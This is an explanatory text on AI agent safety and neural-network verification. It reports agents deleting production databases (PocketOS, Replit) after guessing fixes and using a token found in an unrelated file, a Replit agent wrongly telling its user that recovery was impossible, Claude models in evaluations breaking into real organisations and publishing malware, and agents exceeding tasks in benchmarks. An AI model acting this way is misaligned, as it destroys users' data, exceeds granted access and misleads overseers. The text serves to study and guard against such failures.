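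An AI agent acting on a live computer system faces two dangers familiar from reinforcement learning. It can't be sure what an action will do until it tries, and some actions can't be undone. Unlike an agent in reinforcement learning training, it receives no reward, and its network's weights don't change. The result of a command affects later steps only because it is added to the text the model reads. A new session can start without that text, so an agent that wiped a disk in one session may have no record of the mistake in the next.

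An agent also starts with far more knowledge than an ε-greedy robot. Its training text includes manuals, code and accounts of past outages, so it rarely tries anything as senseless as putting a wet mop in an outlet. But it lacks local knowledge, such as which of two similarly named disks holds the customers' records. Its mistakes therefore tend to look reasonable, which makes them harder to catch.

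### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

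1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details were not the ones the system expected.
2. It guessed that it could fix this by deleting a storage volume, a virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
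4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The token turned out to allow any operation, and Railway's system ran the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. The database and the backups stored with it disappeared in about nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

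When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced what he calls a confession, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model composes such a text after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. The confession also quotes two of the agent's standing instructions, which Crane says match the rules in force. One forbids guessing, and the other forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Read literally, the git rule doesn't cover storage volumes, so it has the same weakness as any list of forbidden actions.

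In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which matches Crane's on the token and the request but differs on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that the token creation page didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable, that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the customer got all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and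 omits the recovery.

At least six safeguards could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless:

| Safeguard | Situation on 24 April |
|---|---|
| The agent stops and asks when its credentials fail | Written rules against guessing, which it broke |
| No credentials in files the agent can read | A token lay in an unrelated file |
| A token limited to its purpose | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
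| Confirmation that an agent cannot supply by itself | None for requests from programs |
| Delayed deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, none for requests from programs |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Railway had them, but Crane did not know |

The missing delay had already affected another customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent.

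### An earlier deletion at Replit

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier. As Fortune reported in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the agent's later explanation, the obstacle this time was a set of database queries that came back empty.

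The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier state would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better recovery tools, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Palmer (2025) announced in October that Replit would also keep deleted databases for seven days. The separation is the most important of these changes, because it still works when an agent ignores an instruction.

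### Tests that reached real systems

Exploring in simulation is safe only if the simulation is sealed off from the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which it was not. Anthropic had set Claude models exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises, the connection was open, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

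In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", which added a fourth case. In the four cases, the models attacked real systems in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, and their instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

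The July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, mainly because the models kept writing that everything they encountered was simulated. Anthropic now thinks it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

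Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and they varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but this was partly luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

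In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this test, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. However, the PocketOS agent was in ordinary use, and when it got stuck, it too acted on a convenient assumption that it could have checked.

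Some cases in 2026 did not come from a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In a case OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models broke out of a test environment that was actually isolated.

### How often do agents cause damage?

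Incidents like these don't show how often things go wrong, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions by customers' agents and used a Claude model to classify them. The model classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would average four irreversible ones, though most irreversible actions do no harm. The figures cover one company's traffic, and the model judged each action without seeing the whole task.

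For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 problem reports about coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss. They rated nearly 60% of the failures high or critical in severity, but users are more likely to report a deleted project than a minor error.

Experiments can measure how often agents go beyond the job they were given, at least on the tasks they test. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that held some junk and the only copy of a set of production passwords. In three permissive tools, agents went beyond the job in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the tool and the model. In a fourth tool, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet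 4.6 went beyond the job in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the tool, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

Telling Claude Code, one of the permissive tools, what it was allowed to touch cut the rate from 17.1% to zero. The reported significance level implies about 76 pairs of runs, too few to rule out a true rate of about 3%. Still, this precaution takes little effort, and few users take it.

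Ji and colleagues varied the instructions more finely, writing 69 routine maintenance tasks in 32 wordings each, from precise to vague, and running three models in various tools. Agents hit the wrong target or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds was 68% when the instruction named its target exactly, but 9% when the wording fitted several objects.

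The size of the possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or production system and could not be undone. Two of the three models were small and cheap, so stronger models may do better.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 150 tasks. In one, the user wanted a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm that the test looked for. Chen and colleagues had picked tasks on which weaker agents had already caused that harm, so the failure rate in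 ordinary work must be far lower. Still, the result suggests that greater ability alone doesn't remove these mistakes.

Developers also train models to avoid destroying users' work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning in which a simulated user made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on a test of whether a model avoids overwriting a user's data: 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5, 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.73 for Luna, the cheapest version. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did so. After the release, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases when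 users ran it without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as with Sol.

### Making a wrong guess harmless

Because agents will keep guessing, engineers try to limit the damage a wrong guess can do. Letting a quadcopter experiment high above the ground works the same way, since it has room to recover from a mistake.

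Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent without permission to delete a volume can't delete one, whatever it guesses. But someone has to work out in advance what the task requires, and a broad token avoids that work, which is how PocketOS came to have one. Railway's project tokens restrict where a program can act, but not necessarily what it can do there. Web domains usually belong to the production system, so a token confined to production might still have allowed the deletion. Crane wants tokens limited by operation as well.

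Separate test and production systems let an agent make its mistakes on a copy. This fails if a password, disk or network connection links the two, as one did in Anthropic's tests. Some jobs can also only be done in production, such as redirecting live traffic or changing a running service's capacity. Ji and colleagues' agents did too much most often on these jobs, in 60% to 77% of runs.

A dry run lists what a command would change without making the changes. Railway's website similarly collects changes for review before they take effect. Neither helps if the person who approves the changes doesn't read the list, or if the agent bypasses the review, as it did at PocketOS. A dry run also can't show how a customer will react to an email.

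Railway (2026) has since applied its 48-hour deletion delay to requests from programs as well. A delay helps if somebody notices the mistake in time, which is likely when a whole database vanishes. Less obvious mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up an oversized cloud database, which the developer discovered six months later through a $2,400 bill. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect files that an agent overwrites.

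Independent backups protect against overwriting if the agent's credentials can't reach them. But they take time to restore and don't include changes made since the last copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover his data, so a company should practise a recovery before it needs one.

Backups and delays protect only what the owner controls. They can't recall an email or undo a break-in at another company, so a safeguard has to stop such actions before they happen. Anthropic found that the filter that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the company's three main incidents.

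## What can be proved about how a neural network will behave?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, multiplies and adds them in layers, and outputs another list. Nobody can tell from the coefficients what it will do, but mathematicians can prove theorems about formulas, and a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has tried.

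A verification query consists of a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y.$$

For a network that controls a car's brakes, $X$ might be every combination of a speed under 50 kilometres an hour and an obstacle closer than 5 metres, and $Y$ every output that applies the brakes. A program called a verifier searches for a proof that every input in $X$ gives an output in $Y$, or for a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. It may run out of time before finding either. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if it would always reach an answer given unlimited time.

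### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a robot has two wheels with throttle settings $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes how hard it is turning:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. An engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.

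The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes ranges through the network one step at a time. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ each lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLU step, each term lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove what the engineer wants. The intervals don't record that one difference is the negative of the other, so the bound allows both terms to be 1 even though at most one can be above 0.

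Splitting the problem into two cases restores the connection between the terms. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second term is 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first term is 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds. If the engineer had asked for $y \le 0.9$ instead, the verifier would have found the counterexample $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

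Branch-and-bound automates this reasoning. The verifier first computes bounds for all of $X$. If they are too loose, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and computes new bounds for the positive and negative cases separately. It drops every case it has proved and splits the rest again. It can also split the input ranges, which works well when a network has few inputs.

Better bounds mean fewer splits. The strongest verifiers use linear bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines and keeps track of the inputs. Write $z$ for $x_1 - x_2$. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$, so

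$$y \le \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1.$$

The $z$ cancels, and the proof needs no split. In a deep network, the verifier usually does have to split, because each line leaves a gap between itself and the true ReLU, and the gaps add up from layer to layer.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Every split can double the number of cases, so a network with $n$ undecided ReLUs may require checking $2^n$ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check. Verification is feasible only because good bounds settle the sign of the input to most ReLUs without a split.

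Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem has a worst-case running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and finding one for any NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them.

Verifying a neural network can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the condition "A or not B or C", and let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then $\text{ReLU}(1 - a - (1-b) - c)$ is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, so a network can check a list of such conditions with one neuron for each. An input such as 0.5 is neither true nor false, but a few more neurons can exclude such values, because $a - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ is zero only when $a$ is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether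 some input passes every check could therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas.

This result concerns the worst case, and verification can be easier in practice. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 this year.

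### What verifiers can do in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, while only seven had finished the previous year's contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, which cancels out 15 correct ones.

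For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run it through the network to check whether it breaks the property.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois and combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage is a bit flattering, since almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (the coefficients that training sets). The results for individual groups of networks vary much more:

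| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

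The field's oldest test case is a set of prototype collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. A typical property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them. The property was false in 47 of the 186 problems.

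The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property of VGG16 and only 62% of those of the transformers. This is partly because of how the proposers chose the problems. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer set leaves out every problem that a simple bound-propagation method could already solve. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear step. To make the problems feasible, the proposers cut the transformers down to two or three layers, and these classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

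One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result should be treated with some caution because the proposers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The organisers also penalised ACT ten times on two other sets of problems.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The winner found 36 images that a network misread after brightness changes of at most 1 to 15 steps on a 255-step scale, although the networks recognise between 82% and 96% of ordinary German signs. The 45 problems come from only nine photographs, and the networks are unusual in having weights rounded to +1 or −1 to save power, so the result doesn't apply to every sign reader in a car. It does show that a network can score well on a test set and still misread many images that are very close to the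 test images.

### Who checks the verifier?

Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. The organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the 13 tools, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect answers. Agate had 955, at least partly because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the long-established nnenum had 58. The winner had one, in a set of artificial problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual search methods don't find them.

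Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation, and two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. If an output lies very close to the limit, the property can hold in exact arithmetic and fail on the computer, or the other way round. The organisers now require the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within $X$. They don't penalise a counterexample whose output falls short of violating the property by less than 0.0001, but they don't use it to overrule another tool's proof either.

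The runner-up was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. nnenum, a tool from the same university that predates coding agents, solved 1,378.

A tool's clean record in a competition is good evidence that it is sound, but not proof. A tool loses points for a false "proof" only if another tool finds the counterexample or the designers planted one. Each rule for pushing bounds through a layer must also be right for infinitely many possible ranges, so testing alone can't establish that it is. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explored whether language models could write such rules and have a separate procedure prove them sound. The models' code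 often contained errors that made it unfit to submit to that procedure.

A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. In the wheel example, suppose the verifier reports that no input with $x_1 \ge x_2$ gives $y > 1$. It can prove this by adding two known facts, $x_1 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 0$, to get $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$, which contradicts $y > 1$. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a plain contradiction like this, so the checker only has to multiply and add. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the verifier Marabou. The VNN-COMP organisers name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal, but for now a tool can report that a property holds without giving a proof.

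### How much robustness can anyone certify?

Many of the properties in the competition concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at a picture if it gives the same answer for every picture whose colour values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

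For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers especially to make such proofs easier. The training method pushes ranges through the network as it learns and penalises bad worst-case outputs as well as ordinary mistakes. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture:

| Pictures and permitted change (ε) | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
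|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 consists of thumbnails in ten categories, such as ships and frogs. TinyImageNet has slightly larger pictures in 200 categories. A computer stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. An ε of 2/255 lets each value change by up to 2, less than 1% of the scale, which a person wouldn't notice. An ε of 8/255 allows a change of only about 3%.

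For these tiny changes, certified accuracy is 13 to 25 percentage points below standard accuracy. The drop in standard accuracy is at least as important. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but training for certification lowers this to about 84% at 2/255 and 57% at 8/255. An engineer who wants the larger guarantee therefore has to accept a network that misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images.

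Some of the gap comes from the verifier rather than the network, because a timeout counts as a failure. At 2/255, the wide network's true robustness could be anywhere from 60.28%, if every timeout is a real failure, to 74.61%, if none is. The normal network had far fewer timeouts, and its figure lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust, even though the timeouts on the wide network alone took more than 16 days of computing.

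The certified changes are small in the physical world too. In one set of problems, the task is to prove that a network still recognises an object after an indoor robot's camera has moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved this in 93 of 100 cases. When a wheeled robot drives over the edge of a carpet, its camera moves thousands of times further.

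### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing can be used on large networks because it relies only on their outputs, not on an analysis of their internals. Cohen and colleagues developed the standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most frequent answer.

A small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. In the worst possible case, a change of length $r$ reduces that share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The answer stays the same as long as this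 is above one half, which is true for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The system estimates $p$ from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then $p$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this gives a radius of 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8. The radius measures the total length of the change across all colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these values, so a change of length 0.8 spread evenly would move each one by fewer than four steps out of 255, about the same as in the table above.

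Smoothing works for a network of any size, including one that outsiders can run but not inspect. However, the guarantee covers the vote and not the underlying network, so the system has to hold a vote on every picture. At 10,000 runs of the network per vote, a camera with 30 frames a second would need 300,000 runs every second. The noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. Finally, smoothing can certify only a picture the system already has, whereas a formal proof can cover a whole region of inputs before the machine leaves the factory.

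Conformal prediction, which the competition tool NNV uses for its largest networks, gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. The tool draws random inputs from $X$ and measures how far each output lies from a predicted value. If it draws 999 and takes the largest distance, a new random input has at most one chance in 1,000 of landing further out. That may be good enough when inputs arrive at random. But the property could still fail for a particular input, and inputs chosen by an attacker or altered by a change of weather are not random draws from $X$.

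### Can anyone prove something about a language model?

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a verifier that can only run the model cannot feasibly prove a property of all its inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts, and in the worst case the verifier has to try every one. A proof therefore needs a set of prompts with structure that the verifier can exploit, such as all those that fit a fixed pattern. The paper also argues against making models easier to bound by limiting how quickly their output can change with the input, because this would stop a model from attending sharply to the one word that matters.

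*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model will respond acceptably to one given prompt, rather than trying to cover all prompts. It explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished one. Suppose the prompt asks for somebody's private email address. After a few steps, the program has found complete refusals with a total probability of 0.45 and complete responses that leak the address with a total probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.30 is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.45 and 0.75. Further exploration can only tighten these bounds, so the user can stop at any time.

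They applied this to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than anything in VNN-COMP. Each of three tasks had 300 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a prompt counted as risky if the model would give an unacceptable response more than 10% of the time. On the toxic-language task, 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and 54 for Qwen3-4B. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as randomly sampling responses, with less computation, because repeated samples of a common response add no information. On the privacy task, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the collection they sampled from were risky for every model, with 95% confidence.

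Another test used two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 49% of the cases where one model's reasoning contained secure code, the answer that followed was still likely enough to be insecure to count as risky. The figure for the other model was 22%. A person who approved the answer after reading only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

These guarantees about large models are real but narrow. Responses could be no longer than 32 tokens, about two lines of text, and the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length. A prompt counts as safe if the model behaves acceptably at least 90% of the time, which is too weak a standard where one bad response can wipe a database. To certify a failure rate below one in a million, BEAVER would have to account for all but a millionth of the probability. "Toxic" here means that Detoxify, a trained classifier, gave the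 text a score of at least 0.5, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are only as good as that definition.

Proofs about a language model's inner workings are at an even earlier stage. To see what a model is computing, researchers often train a simpler replacement for one of its layers, whose parts they can label, for instance as "growing a pathogen". In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound how far such a replacement can differ from the real layer when somebody swaps words in a sentence for synonyms. The bound was substantial in every layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and grew so large in the later layers that they doubt the labels still mean anything there. Retraining one replacement with the bound included in its training objective reduced the bound by about 90%.

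They had to verify each layer separately, because bounds that pass through many layers become too loose to be useful. They propose to chain the layers together by proving that every possible output of one layer falls within the set of inputs for which they verified the next. At the layer they examined most closely, that set was still about five times too small. GPT-2 also isn't very robust. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove the model robust in those cases.

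### When the theorem is true and the machine still fails

The proofs described so far are about formulas. As Russell and colleagues noted, a theorem about a machine also rests on an assumption about its environment and a requirement for its behaviour, and either can be wrong. For ordinary software, the assumption is fairly easy to state because programmers know how the computer works. Engineers have, for instance, proved that a complete operating-system kernel called seL4 meets its specification. The assumption is much harder to state for a robot, because its environment is at best partly known.

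ACAS Xu, a system meant to prevent aircraft collisions, shows how the property being proved can be the wrong one. The well-known properties concern single pieces of advice, such as that the network never gives certain advice in a certain situation. But a series of turns that are each permissible can still bring two aircraft together. Researchers had been proving theorems about these networks for five years by the time Bak and Tran (2022) published *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analyzed the whole loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course and the new course changes the network's next input. Using a simplified version of the system with positions and speeds rounded to a grid, they worked backwards from collisions to find the situations that lead to them. When they couldn't prove the system safe, they made the grid finer until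 they found cases in which the original system also ended in a collision.

According to Sasaki et al., the 2026 ARCH-COMP contest tests such loops in a category for moving systems controlled by neural networks, which complements VNN-COMP's focus on single outputs. The language for writing down properties has also been a limitation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, the format that the verifiers share. VNN-LIB couldn't express a comparison between two runs of the same network, such as "a more worn engine part never gets a longer predicted life", until version 2.0 was released in 2026.

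Assumption A is a problem for networks that take camera images, because nobody has a formula for "every picture of a runway". One set of competition problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its designers put a second neural network in front of it, which generates a runway picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, and the property held in 59 of them. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a wet runway at dusk if the generator never learned to draw one.

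The same problem arises with language. One network in the set with the small sentence classifiers has to recognise when a person is asking whether they're talking to a machine. The designers used software to rewrite each question in many ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all as $X$. Another paraphrase could fall outside the box, and the box also contains points that correspond to no sentence. The winner found counterexamples to 662 of the set's 1,080 properties, but a counterexample would be harmless if it were at a point that corresponds to no sentence.

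The criticism that formal verification proves the wrong things about the wrong networks is fair when somebody presents a robustness certificate as evidence that a car is safe. It is also a reason to doubt proposals for AI with guaranteed safety, which would need a correct A and B for much more capable systems. The criticism is much weaker against narrow properties of small controllers. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, so A is just a list of ranges. An aircraft can measure whether it is inside those ranges and switch to a simpler procedure when it isn't. Nobody can reliably do the same when A is "the picture resembles the training data".

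Failed proofs are also useful because they can produce counterexamples. A counterexample is a specific input that anyone can test on the network, so nobody has to trust the verifier that found it. The collisions that Bak and Tran found are counterexamples, and engineers can use such results to fix a prototype before it flies.

A machine's safety may also depend on only a small part of it. Some of the safety filters described earlier rely on a formula that is positive or zero wherever the robot is safe. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a small neural network serves as that formula. The verifier has to show, for every state within given bounds, that the network never labels a forbidden state safe and that a robot in a safe state stays in one. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. The policy behind such a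 filter can be any size, because the proof doesn't depend on it. However, the proof applies to a real robot only if the equations of motion that the designers built into the problem match how the robot moves.

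## How much can testing show about a system nobody can read?

Most of the networks in use are too large for a useful proof, or work in surroundings that nobody can describe precisely enough for one. Their makers instead test them by running the system many times and counting the failures. Testing works on a black-box model, which people can run but whose inner workings they can't read. How much testing establishes depends on the number of trials, how closely they resemble real use, and whether the testers try the conditions that cause failures.

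### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who have seen no failure want to know how large $p$ could still be. By the usual convention, they rule out any $p$ that would have given such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

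$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

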